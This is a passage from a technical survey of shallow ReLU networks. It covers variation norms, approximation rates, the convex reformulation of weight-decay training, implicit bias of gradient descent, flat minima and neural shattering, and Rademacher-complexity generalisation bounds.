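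In three dimensions, the bump with k = 2 has a norm of about 46.3, of which 16 comes from the sphere ‖x‖ = 1, where the second derivative jumps. The Gaussian e^(−2‖x‖²) has the same height and curvature at the top but no edge, and its norm is about 14. In five dimensions, the bump with k = 2 has an infinite norm.

Narrower bumps have larger norms. Replacing f(x) with f(x/ε) multiplies the norm by 1/ε, so a bump with k = 2 and radius 0.1 has a norm of about 463 in three dimensions. Ongie and colleagues point out that this is desirable, because otherwise the smallest-norm fit to a data set could be a collection of spikes at the data points.

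If k grows with the dimension d, the norm remains finite but still rises. For k = (d + 1)/2 + 2, it lies between d(d + 5) and 2d(d + 5), or between about 10,700 and 21,400 when d = 101. Part of the increase occurs because (1 − r²)^k becomes narrower as k grows. The infinitely differentiable profile e^(−1/(1 − r²)) gives a bump with finite norm in every odd dimension from 3 upwards.

A function without any special structure has a finite ReLU norm if it is smooth enough, but the smoothness required also increases with d. On a bounded domain, square-integrable derivatives up to order (d + 3)/2 are enough, according to an embedding that *Shallow ReLUˢ Networks in Lᵖ-Type and Sobolev Spaces* uses. Frozen ReLU neurons produce the Sobolev space of the same order. In 30 dimensions this order is 16.5, whereas a single neuron has a kink and a norm of only 1.

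### A pyramid has infinite cost

In two or more dimensions, many piecewise linear functions have infinite norm, even though they look like natural targets for a ReLU network. One example is the pyramid f(x) = (1 − |x₁| − |x₂|)₊ in the plane. Its integral over the line x₁ = b is (1 − |b|)² for |b| < 1 and zero otherwise. The Laplacian becomes two derivatives in b, and the second derivative of this integral jumps from 2 to 0 at b = 1. In the plane, the tomographic filter takes one more derivative and then a Hilbert transform, which turns the jump into a multiple of 1/(b − 1). The absolute value of that function has an infinite integral. The same happens in all nearby directions, so the total variation is infinite too.

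The jump comes from the corner (1, 0), where three creases end. Suppose that creases with slope changes c_i leave a corner in the directions u_i. In direction w, the jump is then

Σ c_i/(w·u_i).

Each term becomes infinite as w turns perpendicular to its u_i, and only a crease in the opposite direction can cancel it. The sum is therefore zero for every w only if each crease continues straight through the corner with the same slope change. The pyramid's creases do this at its top but not at its four outer corners. The creases of a finite ReLU network always do, because they are complete lines.

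Ongie and colleagues proved that almost every piecewise linear function that vanishes outside a bounded region has infinite cost when d is at least 2. They could not rule out every exception, but conjectured that a continuous piecewise linear function has finite cost only if it is a finite-width network. *Piecewise Linear Functions Representable with Infinite Width Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves the conjecture. This rules out the exceptions, because the creases of a finite-width network extend to infinity. Finite-width networks can still approximate the pyramid as closely as we like on any bounded region, but their total output weight grows without limit as the error shrinks.

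### A test on the Fourier transform

We can often bound the cost of a function without its Radon transform. Write f as a superposition of waves, f(x) = ∫ f̂(ω) e^(iω·x) dω. A wave with frequency ω is a ridge function whose profile has a second derivative of at most ‖ω‖². On the unit ball it costs at most 2‖ω‖², and hence

cost of f ≤ 2 ∫ ‖ω‖² |f̂(ω)| dω.

*Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) uses a similar condition for sigmoids, with ‖ω‖ in place of ‖ω‖². A steep sigmoid is almost a step, and the output weights of steps have to add up to the changes in a function's height, while those of ReLU neurons have to add up to the changes in its slope. For a wave of fixed amplitude, the total change in height over a given distance grows like ‖ω‖, and the total change in slope grows like ‖ω‖².

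For the Gaussian bump exp(−‖x‖²/(2s²)), f̂ is the density of a random vector with d independent normal coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1/s². The integral of ‖ω‖²|f̂| is therefore d/s², and the integral of ‖ω‖|f̂| is at most √d/s. With s = 1 and 30 inputs, the bump's norm is at most 60 for the ReLU and at most about 11 for steps.

The test can give an infinite or overly large bound for functions with a small norm. The bound is infinite for a single ReLU neuron because its kink contains too many high frequencies. For the Gaussian, the bound grows like 1/s² as the bump narrows, but the true norm grows only like 1/s. In three dimensions with s = 0.1, the bound is 600 and the norm on the whole space is about 70.

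### Adjustable neurons against fixed functions

A function with a small variation norm M can be approximated well with few neurons. By Maurey's sampling argument, drawing K neurons at random, in proportion to their share of the total variation, gives a typical error of at most MC/√K, where C is the largest root-mean-square size of a neuron. The factor 1/√K arises because averaging K independent draws divides the variance by K. For sigmoids, Barron's theorem likewise gives a squared error of order 1/K.

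Random thresholds are inefficient, though, because they cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. For x²/2 = ∫₀¹ (x − b)₊ db on the interval from 0 to 1, a hundred random thresholds give a typical error of 0.018, while a hundred evenly spaced thresholds with suitable weights give an error of about 0.000009.

With d inputs, the parameters (w, b) of normalised neurons form a d-dimensional set. If we spread K neurons evenly over it, neighbours are about δ = K^(−1/d) apart. A combination of a few neighbours can reproduce any other neuron exactly, except in a strip of width about δ around its crease, where the error is at most a constant multiple of δ. The mean squared error is then of order δ² · δ = δ³, so the root-mean-square error is of order δ^(3/2) = K^(−3/(2d)).

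The proof in *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* uses this construction and random sampling together. It replaces every neuron in f with its combination of the K evenly spread neurons, which gives a first approximation. What remains is a sum of small differences, each of size K^(−3/(2d)) instead of 1. Sampling K of these differences adds K neurons and reduces the error by another factor of √K. The total error is of order

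K^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)),

the rate that Siegel and Xu had proved for the ordinary variation space.

The K evenly spread neurons are the same for every f, so on their own they give an approximation by K fixed functions, with error K^(−3/(2d)). A rough count shows why no other fixed set can do much better. The count uses ridge functions that oscillate once or twice within a strip of width 1/R and are zero elsewhere. If the oscillations have height 1/R, the slope changes by a total of order 1, so the norm is of order 1, and the root-mean-square size is R^(−3/2). There are about R^(d−1) sufficiently different directions and R offsets, which gives about R^d such functions, nearly perpendicular to one another. If R is chosen so that there are 2K of them, any K fixed functions can account for at most about half of their total mean square. At least one of them is therefore approximated with an error of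 order R^(−3/2), which is K^(−3/(2d)).

At d = 30 and K = 10⁶, ignoring constants, the error is about 0.0005 with adjustable neurons and about 0.5 with fixed functions. Reaching 0.0005 with fixed functions would take about 10⁶⁶ of them. The ratio between the two errors is √K in every dimension, but in three dimensions the errors are 0.000001 and 0.001, so a fixed set may well be good enough. The lower limit on the error of fixed functions also applies to networks with frozen hidden neurons and to kernel methods, because their functions are fixed before the outputs are known.

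The constants in these rates depend on d, and the proofs don't guarantee that they are small. The proofs also show only that good neurons exist, and a training algorithm may not find them.

### Rates for other activations

The strip argument also applies to the powers (t)₊^s, where s = 0 is the step function. Two neighbouring neurons differ by about δ^s within the strip, so K fixed neurons reach an error of K^(−(2s+1)/(2d)) and K adjustable ones reach K^(−1/2−(2s+1)/(2d)). *Shallow ReLUˢ Networks in Lᵖ-Type and Sobolev Spaces* states that the rate for adjustable neurons holds even for the largest error anywhere on the domain. With 30 inputs and a million neurons, and ignoring constants, the errors are as follows.

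| Activation | Adjustable neurons | Fixed functions |
|---|---|---|
| Step function | 0.0008 | 0.8 |
| ReLU | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Squared ReLU | 0.0003 | 0.3 |
| Cubic ReLU | 0.0002 | 0.2 |

The higher powers have faster rates but smaller function spaces, so their rates do not apply to a function with a kink.

For a sigmoid with weights of length 1, neurons change smoothly with their parameters and combining more neighbouring neurons gives a better match, so the error can fall faster than any power of 1/K. If the weights can have any length, sigmoids can be almost as sharp as steps, and this advantage disappears.

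Lu and Huang (2025), in *Approximation Rates of Shallow Neural Networks*, review the approximation rates that Siegel and Xu proved in 2020 for general activations. A periodic activation gives a rate of K^(−1/2) for every function f with a finite ∫ |f̂(ω)| dω, a weaker condition than Barron's. For a general bounded activation, the proven rate under Barron's condition is only K^(−1/4), though Siegel and Xu conjectured K^(−1/2). If the activation and its derivative decay quickly enough and f is slightly smoother, the rate is a little better than K^(−1/2), but the improvement shrinks as d grows.

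For cosine neurons, the rate is K^(−1/2−s/d) when ∫ (1 + ‖ω‖)^s |f̂(ω)| dω is finite. The proof can again combine a fixed part with a random one, by keeping a grid of about K waves with frequencies up to K^(1/d) and sampling K of the others. The others have small amplitudes because the integral is finite and gives more weight to high frequencies. With 30 inputs, a million neurons and s = 2, the rate is about 0.0004.

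Lu and Huang also argue that the rate for decaying activations cannot be improved. Their proof concludes that the error grows like √K, which is impossible because a network with all its output weights at zero has an error that does not grow. Their argument therefore does not settle whether the rate can be improved.

### The shape of the domain

The ordinary seminorm charges the same for every crease, wherever it lies. On the unit ball, however, a neuron (w·x − t)₊ with t close to 1 is non-zero only on a small cap of height 1 − t. *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* therefore multiplies each output weight by

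(1 − t)^((d+2)/4).

In 30 dimensions the exponent is 8, so a neuron with threshold 0.9 adds a hundred-millionth as much to the norm as a neuron with threshold 0. The resulting weighted variation space is strictly larger than the ordinary one, yet K neurons approximate its functions at the same rate. This is because the fixed neurons match a neuron near the boundary much more accurately, with an error proportional to its weight in the norm, so the smaller weights do not increase the sampling error.

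The function √(1 − x₁) on the unit disc shows the difference. Its slope becomes infinite at the point (1, 0), whereas every function with finite ordinary variation norm has bounded slopes. With d = 2 the weight is 1 − t, and the curvature contributes

∫ (1 − t) · ¼(1 − t)^(−3/2) dt = √2/2 ≈ 0.71

to the weighted cost, with t running from −1 to 1. On a square, the corresponding weight is the square root of the crease's length inside the square. A crease parallel to a side keeps its full length right up to that side, so the same integral is infinite there. Only creases that cut off a corner become cheap. The set of functions that networks approximate at a given rate thus depends on the shape of the domain, and in 2023 nobody had a complete description of it for two or more inputs.

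The weight also suggests a new training penalty, |a|‖w‖(1 − b/‖w‖)^((d+2)/4) for each neuron. For inputs spread evenly over the ball, the weight falls as the region where the neuron is active shrinks. *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* proposes but does not test a version for general data, in which the penalty is proportional to the number of data points in that region. The threshold penalty that Boursier and Flammarion studied instead increases with a kink's distance from the origin.

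*Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (Li, Shi and Zhou, 2026) extends the theory to all positive integer powers (t)₊^s, with the weight (1 − t)^((d+2s)/4). It also shows that the approximating networks need not have large weights, since their weighted cost stays below a constant times the norm of f, however many neurons they have.

They then asked how well the function of smallest weighted norm recovers f from its exact values at given points. Let h be the fill distance, the largest distance from a point in the ball to the nearest data point. For the ReLU and sufficiently small h, the root-mean-square error is at most a constant times h^(3/4)‖f‖. Li and colleagues prove that this order is the best possible when all data points stay at least κh from the boundary, for some fixed κ > 0.

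A single neuron shows this. If its cap has height κh, the neuron is zero at every data point, so the fit of smallest norm is the zero function and its error is the whole neuron. Up to constants, the neuron's root-mean-square size is h^((d+5)/4) and its weighted cost is at most h^((d+2)/4), so the error relative to the cost is at least of order h^(3/4). The fill distance h of N points is at least N^(−1/d), so for a million points in 30 dimensions h is at least 0.63 and h^(3/4) is at least 0.7.

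## Does training find the function of smallest norm?

The theory so far describes the function of smallest norm that fits a data set, but training may end at a different function. With weight decay, the norm is part of the training objective, so the best weights give a function of smallest norm, and the difficulty is finding them. Without weight decay, the training loss does not depend on the norm, so any preference for a small norm must come from gradient descent.

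### The best weights under weight decay

Ongie and Parhi give conditions under which minimising over weights and minimising over functions give the same result. The network must be a shallow ReLU network with a free affine part and at least N hidden neurons, and the data points must be distinct and not all lie on one hyperplane. Any weights that minimise the training loss plus weight decay then give a function that minimises the loss plus a multiple of the variation norm. The same holds if the network has to fit the data exactly.

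The converse holds only for functions that a finite network can represent. In the four-point example, the fit with a quadratic piece has the smallest norm, but no finite network can represent it. A network can also be too narrow to fit the data. For example, one hidden neuron and an affine part can't fit (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0), (3, 1), because these points require two kinks.

Even a wide network can get stuck above the minimum, as Drabik and colleagues found. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, removed this obstacle by rewriting the training problem as a convex one. Leave out the thresholds for simplicity, and call the set of data points on which a neuron is active its activation pattern. Suppose two neurons have the same pattern and positive output weights a₁ and a₂. A single neuron with output weight 1 and hidden weights a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ also has this pattern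 and gives the same outputs on the data. By the triangle inequality, it costs no more:

‖a₁w₁ + a₂w₂‖ ≤ a₁‖w₁‖ + a₂‖w₂‖.

So each pattern needs at most one neuron with a positive output weight and one with a negative output weight. For a fixed pattern, the outputs are linear in the hidden weights, and linear inequalities keep each neuron in its pattern. The penalty is a sum of lengths, which is convex. A convex solver can therefore find the global minimum.

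The number of patterns limits the method. For N points in general position in d dimensions, the number is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients "N − 1 choose k" for k from 0 to d − 1. For 100 points, there are 200 patterns in two dimensions and about 3.8 trillion in ten.

Some of this difficulty is probably unavoidable. *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* (Wang and Pilanci, 2023) proves that getting within about 0.6% of the minimum under weight decay is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every data set unless P = NP.

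Another lower bound depends on a hypothesis that has since been refuted. Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality*, showed that brute-force search is essentially the best possible method for training without a penalty if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The running time of this search is N raised to a power that grows with d. The hypothesis states that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The refutation does not by itself provide a faster way to train networks, and it does not affect the NP-hardness result.

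### Several tasks make the solution unique

Weight decay has a different effect when one network learns several tasks at once, because the norm is then the sum of the lengths of the neurons' output weight vectors.

Take the data (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 3) again, and add a second task with the values 0, 1, 1, 1 at the same inputs. Joining the points with straight lines changes the two slopes by (1, −1) at x = 1 and by (1, 0) at x = 2, which gives a norm of √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41. For the first task alone, the fit with a single kink at x = 1.5 had the same norm as the straight-line fit. With both tasks, that kink contributes 2 and the second task's kink at x = 1 contributes 1, for a total of 3. Sharing a kink between tasks gives a smaller norm, so the better fit has its kinks at the data points.

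Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024), in *A New Neural Kernel Regime*, proved that with one input and several tasks, joining the points with straight lines is almost always the only smallest-norm solution. This fit also minimises ∫ f′(x)² dx, a Hilbert-space penalty. Each task therefore gets the same solution a kernel method would give, even though the norm of the whole network does not come from an inner product.

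With several inputs, they found an approximate version of this result for large numbers of tasks. Suppose neuron k already has output weights of total length A_k for the other tasks. Adding a new task with a weight a_k changes this length to

√(A_k² + a_k²) ≈ A_k + a_k²/(2A_k).

For A_k = 10 and a_k = 1, the exact value is 10.0499 and the approximation is 10.05. The penalty on the new task's weights is therefore almost quadratic, as in a kernel method whose kernel comes from the neurons the tasks share.

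### Classification without a penalty

Suppose the labels y_i are 1 and −1. The logistic loss of an example is log(1 + e^(−y_i f(x_i))), which is always positive but tends to zero as y_i f(x_i) grows. Once a network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its outputs always lowers the loss further. The weights grow without limit, so only their direction can converge.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that when gradient descent trains a linear classifier f(x) = w·x on separable data, the direction of w converges to the one with the largest margin. The margin is the smallest value of y_i f(x_i) over the data when w has length 1. When the weights are large, nearly all the loss comes from the examples closest to the boundary. If y_i f(x_i) is 1 for one example and 2 for another when w has length 1, their losses at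 length 10 are about e^(−10) and e^(−20), a ratio of 22,000. The direction converges very slowly, so the classifier can keep changing long after the training error reaches zero. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, a 2022 survey, describes the same result for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) extends this result to very wide shallow networks in which training changes all the weights. In these networks, gradient flow leads to the classifier with the largest margin among functions whose F1 norm is at most 1. This norm includes the thresholds as well as the weights, as the penalty of Boursier and Flammarion does.

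The proof relies on activations for which scaling all of a neuron's weights by r multiplies its output by r². Let θ be the direction of a neuron's weights, including its output weight, φ(θ, x) its output when these weights have length 1, and p_i the share of the total loss that comes from example i. Define

J(θ) = Σ p_i y_i φ(θ, x_i).

When time is rescaled so that the flow follows the logarithm of the loss, the squared length of a neuron's weights grows at the rate 4J(θ). If the shares p_i converge, neurons in the directions with the largest J grow exponentially faster than the others. For example, if J is 1 in one direction and 0.9 in another, the ratio of their squared lengths grows by a factor of about 55 over 10 units of time and about 22,000 over 25. After the weights are rescaled, only neurons at the maximum M of J remain in the limit. As the loss goes to zero, only examples with the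 smallest margin keep a positive share p_i.

These two facts imply that the limit of training has the largest possible margin among functions with norm at most 1. For any such function f, the smallest margin is at most the weighted average Σ p_i y_i f(x_i), which is at most M. For the limit of training, the first inequality is an equality because all examples with p_i > 0 have the smallest margin, and the second is an equality because all its neurons have J = M.

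The theorem requires the neurons to cover every direction initially, as they do under a Gaussian initialisation in the limit of infinite width. If all neurons start with identical weights, they stay identical. Chizat and Bach also assume that the shares p_i and the distribution of directions converge, and leave the proof of this as an open problem. The main theorem covers the squared ReLU but not the ReLU, because the proof fails at the ReLU's kink. Their partial result for the ReLU replaces the finite data set with a continuous distribution of inputs and requires a convergence assumption that they consider too strong. The results also give no bound on the training time or on the width a network needs.

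If gradient descent trains only the output weights, it instead reaches the largest margin in the Hilbert space F2. Chizat and Bach compared this with training both layers, using ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons. The first two input coordinates came from nine discs in a 3 × 3 grid, each disc with a random label. Any further coordinates, at least thirteen in the largest case, contained only noise. In two dimensions, training both layers gave boundaries made of straight pieces, while training only the output layer gave smooth ones. In higher dimensions, training both layers gave a lower test error.

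Another of their experiments shows that a single training run can pass through both regimes. They started a network with very large weights (standard deviation 40) and used a small initial step size. The classifier first approached the largest margin for the tangent kernel, and later the largest margin in F1.

### Squared loss on perpendicular inputs

With the squared loss, training can reach zero loss at finite weights and stop there, so the learned function depends on the whole training path. In the kernel regime, training finds the interpolant closest to the starting function in the RKHS norm. When the hidden weights move substantially, exact results exist only for special data.

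The clearest case has inputs of length 1 that are all perpendicular to one another, and neurons without thresholds. Suppose 32 examples have the label 1. One neuron with hidden weights Σ x_i, summed over these examples, and output weight 1 fits all of them and is zero on the rest. Its variation norm is √32 ≈ 5.7, whereas using one neuron per example would give 32. A second neuron can fit the examples with negative labels in the same way. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) proves that gradient flow finds such a network if the initial weights are small enough. As the initial weights approach zero, the sum of squared weights in the trained network approaches its minimum, and therefore so does the variation norm.

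When the inputs are perpendicular, training needs an enormous network to find the function of smallest norm. A neuron that is inactive on an example gets no gradient from it, and gradients from the other examples can't activate it because their inputs are perpendicular to that example's. A neuron with random weights starts out active on all 32 examples with probability 1 in 2³², or about one in four billion. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that networks with fewer than roughly 2^N neurons, where N is the number of examples, miss the smallest norm with high probability.

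Town and colleagues then analyzed training at moderate widths, from a multiple of log N up to far below 2^(N/2). If the initial weights are very small, all neurons stay close to zero for a long time. Then one grows quickly, fits the examples on which it is active and whose labels have the right sign, and stops changing. After another long pause, the next neuron grows and fits some of the remaining examples. In a run with 64 inputs and six neurons, the loss fell in sudden steps, at times that Town and colleagues had computed without training the network.

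We can estimate the sum of squared weights if each new neuron fits half of the remaining examples. With 32 examples, the groups have sizes 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the sum is 4 + 2.8 + 2 + 1.4 + 1 + 1 ≈ 12.2, about twice the minimum of 5.7. This is consistent with the theorem, in which the sum grows like √N and stays within a constant factor of the smallest possible value.

### Random inputs and a counterexample

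Independent random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies gradient descent with small but finite steps on such inputs, for models with one or two ReLU neurons whose output weights stay fixed at 1 or −1. If the inputs have d independent coordinates with variance 1, and d is at least a large multiple of N², then with high probability the hidden weights end at a distance of order √(N/d) from the smallest weights that minimise the loss.

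With N = 100 and d = 1,000,000, this distance is about 0.01, apart from constants. But the smallest weights that fit the data are also about that long, because each input has length about √d, and fitting labels of size 1 then takes weights of length about √(N/d). Gradient descent therefore ends close to the smallest weights in absolute terms, but the distance may not be small compared with their length.

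For general data, there may be no simple rule for which solution training finds. Vardi and Shamir (2021) proved in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* that no explicit function of the weights determines which of the exact fits gradient flow reaches, even for a single ReLU neuron. According to Lai and colleagues, the counterexample uses three data points in three dimensions.

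A three-point example also shows how gradient flow can miss the smallest norm. Take a neuron (w·x)₊ with output weight 1 and these data, where δ is a very small positive number:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, −δ, δ) | 3δ |

Training starts with w close to zero and the neuron active on all three inputs. The third input is so short that its gradient is small, so the neuron fits the first two examples first and reaches w ≈ (1, −1, 0). It then slowly fits the third, which moves w in the direction (0, −1, 1) and makes the neuron inactive on the second input. The second example then stops affecting training, but the change it caused earlier remains in the weights. Training ends at about (1, −2, 1), whose squared length is 6. The weights (1, −1.5, 1.5) also fit all three examples, and their squared length is only 5.5.

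If a single ReLU neuron can fit the data exactly and no label is negative, gradient flow ends at most twice as far from its starting point as the closest exact fit, w*. An active example with a positive label pulls w·x towards w*·x. An active example with the label 0 pulls w·x down towards zero, and w*·x is zero or less. Neither can increase the distance between w and w*, so the bound follows from the triangle inequality. A strictly increasing activation, such as the leaky ReLU, always passes on some gradient, and a single neuron with such an activation does reach the exact fit closest to its starting point.

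### Weak weight decay is different from none

In the kernel regime, training without weight decay gives the same result as training with an extremely weak penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this equivalence fails for wide networks with smooth activations when the hidden neurons learn.

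The loss (1 − θ₁θ₂)² is zero everywhere on the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1, and the point where the weights end up depends on the training method. Gradient flow keeps θ₁² − θ₂² constant, so from (2, 0) it stops at about (2.06, 0.49). With weak weight decay, the weights reach the curve and then slide slowly along it to (1, 1), where θ₁² + θ₂² is smallest. A weak penalty on the distance from the start moves them to about (2.11, 0.47) instead. All points on this curve represent the same function, but in a larger network, different weights that fit the data can make different predictions on new inputs.

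Whittle and colleagues propose measuring the distance along the curved surface that gradient flow follows, or penalising the squared length of the training path. These penalties don't shift gradient flow's solution. The theorem does not cover the ReLU, and it concerns penalties on the weights, so it does not determine how far gradient flow ends from the smallest variation norm.

### Large steps favour flat minima

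Unlike gradient flow, gradient descent with ordinary step sizes can settle only at flat minima, where the second derivative of the loss is at most 2/η in every direction for learning rate η. Near a minimum, if the second derivative in some direction is λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηλ. If λ is larger than 2/η, the distance grows with every step. In practice, the largest second derivative often rises during training until it hovers around 2/η, a state that researchers call the edge of stability.

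Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, show that flatness limits a weighted variation norm. Their network has a free constant, and their loss is half the average squared error. For an exact fit, the largest second derivative is at least the squared length of the average gradient of f with respect to the weights, averaged over the data points. The free constant contributes 1 to this squared length. For a hidden neuron with direction u and threshold t, let P be the fraction of data points on which it is active, E the average of u·x − t over those points, and m their mean. The average gradient has length ‖w‖PE in the output weight and |a|P√(1 + ‖m‖²) in the hidden weights and threshold. By the inequality p² + q² ≥ 2pq, which also turned weight decay into a sum of |a|‖w‖, the neuron contributes at least

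2|a|‖w‖ · g, with g = P² E √(1 + ‖m‖²).

Summing over all neurons gives

Σ |a_k|‖w_k‖ g_k ≤ 1/η − 1/2.

Liang and colleagues use the smaller of the values of g at a neuron and its mirror image (−u, −t), since they differ only by an affine function. A positive training loss L raises the bound by (R + 1)√(2L), where R is the length of the longest input. For an exact fit, a learning rate of 0.5 limits the weighted norm to at most 1.5, and a learning rate of 2 forces it to zero, so the function must be affine wherever g is positive.

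The bound is weak for neurons that are active on few data points, because g contains the factor P². For inputs spread evenly over the unit ball, g falls like (1 − t)^(d+2) as the threshold t approaches 1. In ten dimensions, g is about 10⁻¹² for a neuron with threshold 0.9, ignoring constants, so the neuron can have a very large output weight even at a flat minimum.

### Neural shattering

A high-dimensional ball has room for exponentially many non-overlapping caps. A network can place a neuron with a large output weight on each cap while barely increasing the weighted norm. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering, where the neurons divide the data into small pieces and only a few neurons fit each piece. They also use it to construct functions that are hard to learn, because most caps contain too few examples to determine the function's values there.

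For stable minima on N examples spread evenly over the d-dimensional ball, the difference between training and test error is at most of order N^(−1/(2d+2)), apart from logarithms. In the worst case over this class, any estimate of the test error is off by at least order N^(−2/(d+1)). When d is at least 2, the same lower bound applies to the worst-case squared error of any method that estimates a function of bounded weighted norm from noisy values. For functions with small unweighted variation norm, as weight decay gives, the difference between training and test error is at most of order N^(−1/4) in any dimension. Halving N^(−1/4) takes 16 times as many examples, while halving N^(−2/(d+1)) takes about 46,000 times as many when d is 30.

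Liang and colleagues tested this with 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions and a network with 2,048 hidden neurons. With a learning rate of 0.9 and no weight decay, each neuron ended up active on at most about 10% of the data. The mean squared error, apparently measured against the noiseless function, was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1, so the network had fitted the noise. With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay, all neurons stayed active and the error was about 0.06. The comparison can't separate the effects of learning rate and weight decay because both changed. A linear target also suits weight decay because it has a small variation norm.

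They also varied the number of examples N from 32 to 512 and the dimension from one to five. Without weight decay, the error fell roughly as N^(−0.1) in five dimensions. With weight decay and a smaller learning rate, it fell faster than N^(−0.5).

### The shape of the data

Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, ask which data sets allow shattering. Their bounds apply to any weights at which the largest second derivative is at most 2/η, even if training has not reached a minimum. First, they consider inputs that are spread evenly over all directions, with a fraction ε^α of them within a distance ε of the unit sphere. A small α puts more of the data near the boundary. With bounded weighted norm, the worst-case gap between training and test error is at least of order

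N^(−2α/(d−1+2α)).

In 30 dimensions, the exponent is about 0.26 for α = 5, 0.065 for α = 1 and 0.007 for α = 0.1.

On the sphere itself, stability does not prevent memorising. A hyperplane can separate any data point on a sphere from the others, so a network can have one neuron for each example, active only on that example. Each neuron's effect on the second derivatives is divided by N, the number of examples. Liang and colleagues prove that a network with at most N such neurons can fit any labels of size at most D, with a largest second derivative of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/N. For 10,000 examples with labels between −1 and 1, this bound is 1.0003, so the network is stable at any learning rate up to almost 2, even if the labels are random.

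Low-dimensional structure has the opposite effect. If the inputs come from a fixed number of m-dimensional balls inside a d-dimensional space, the upper bound on the gap has order N^(−1/(2m+4)), with m in place of d in the exponent. For example, when all the data lie on a few lines, a neuron's hyperplane meets each line in at most one point unless it contains the line, so there are far fewer ways to isolate small groups of examples. In experiments with inputs on 20 lines, the error fell at nearly the same rate in spaces of 10 to 500 dimensions.

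In 50 dimensions, Liang and colleagues trained the same network on noisy data from a sphere and, separately, from 20 lines. On the sphere, most neurons were active on less than 10% of the data, and the squared error against the noiseless target was about 1.02, again the noise level. On the lines, many neurons were active on 10% to 40% of the data, and the error was about 0.07.

They also compared 30,000 MNIST images with random Gaussian inputs, using the same target function for both. The network soon fitted the noisy labels of the Gaussian inputs exactly, but resisted overfitting the images for tens of thousands of steps. Its errors were larger on images near the edge of the data, where a hyperplane can separate an image from most of the others.

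## From small norm to generalisation

The argument that a small norm leads to good predictions has two premises. The first is that training finds a function whose variation norm is at most some moderate number B. The second is that the functions with norm at most B form such a small class that none of them can do much better on the training data than on new data. If both hold, the network's test error must be close to its training error. The first premise holds at the weights that minimise the training loss with weight decay, but it can fail elsewhere. For example, the flat minima that Liang and colleagues studied can have very large norms. The second premise does not depend on how training works, so we can check it separately.

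### How well a class can match random signs

Let τ_1, …, τ_N be independent random signs, each 1 or −1 with probability ½. The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions on the inputs x_1, …, x_N is

E sup (1/N) Σ τ_i f(x_i),

where the supremum runs over all f in the class. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because the signs average out. A class that can produce every pattern of 1 and −1 on the inputs has complexity of at least 1.

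Suppose that changing a prediction by u changes the loss by at most G|u|. (For the absolute error |f(x) − y|, G is 1.) Then the largest amount by which any function in the class has a test error above its training error is, on average over training sets, at most 2G times the Rademacher complexity. The random signs come from comparing the training set with a second set of N fresh examples, whose average loss estimates the test error. Swapping the i-th examples of the two sets does not change the distribution of the difference between their average losses, so we can multiply the i-th term of that difference by a random sign. Each set then contributes at most G times the Rademacher complexity.

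For the variation norm, take inputs of length at most 1 and ReLU neurons with ‖w‖ = 1 and thresholds between −1 and 1. A function with norm at most B is a combination of neurons with total weight at most B. To match the signs as well as possible, it should put all its weight on the best neuron, so the supremum is

(B/N) sup |Σ τ_i (w·x_i − b)₊|

over all w and b. Removing the absolute value at most halves the expectation, because the signs are symmetric. By a lemma of Talagrand, applying a function with slopes of at most 1 to each term cannot increase the expected supremum, so we can also drop the ReLU. What remains is Σ τ_i (w·x_i − b), which is at most ‖Σ τ_i x_i‖ + |Σ τ_i|. The cross terms between different signs average to zero, so each of these two parts has a mean of at most √N. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most 4B/√N, and the gap between test and training error is on average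 at most

8GB/√N.

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* derives a bound of the same form. The number of neurons does not appear in the bound, so networks of ten neurons and a million neurons have the same guarantee if their norms are equal. With G = 1 and B = 1, 6,400 examples guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. For the three-dimensional bump with norm 46.3, the same guarantee requires about 14 million examples. If the inputs have length up to r instead of 1, the bound grows by a factor of r, which is √d when every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. The dimension can therefore still affect the bound through r and B. If the network has a free affine part, its coefficients need a separate limit.

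The bound also implies a minimum norm for fitting random labels. A class that can fit every pattern of 1 and −1 has complexity of at least 1, so B must be at least √N/4, or 25 for 10,000 examples. For perpendicular inputs of length 1 and equally many labels of each sign, two neurons with total norm √(2N), or about 141, are enough, so the order √N is correct. Unlike the number of weights, the norm can distinguish a network that has learned a simple rule from one that has memorised random labels, like those of Zhang and colleagues.

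### Noisy examples and weight decay

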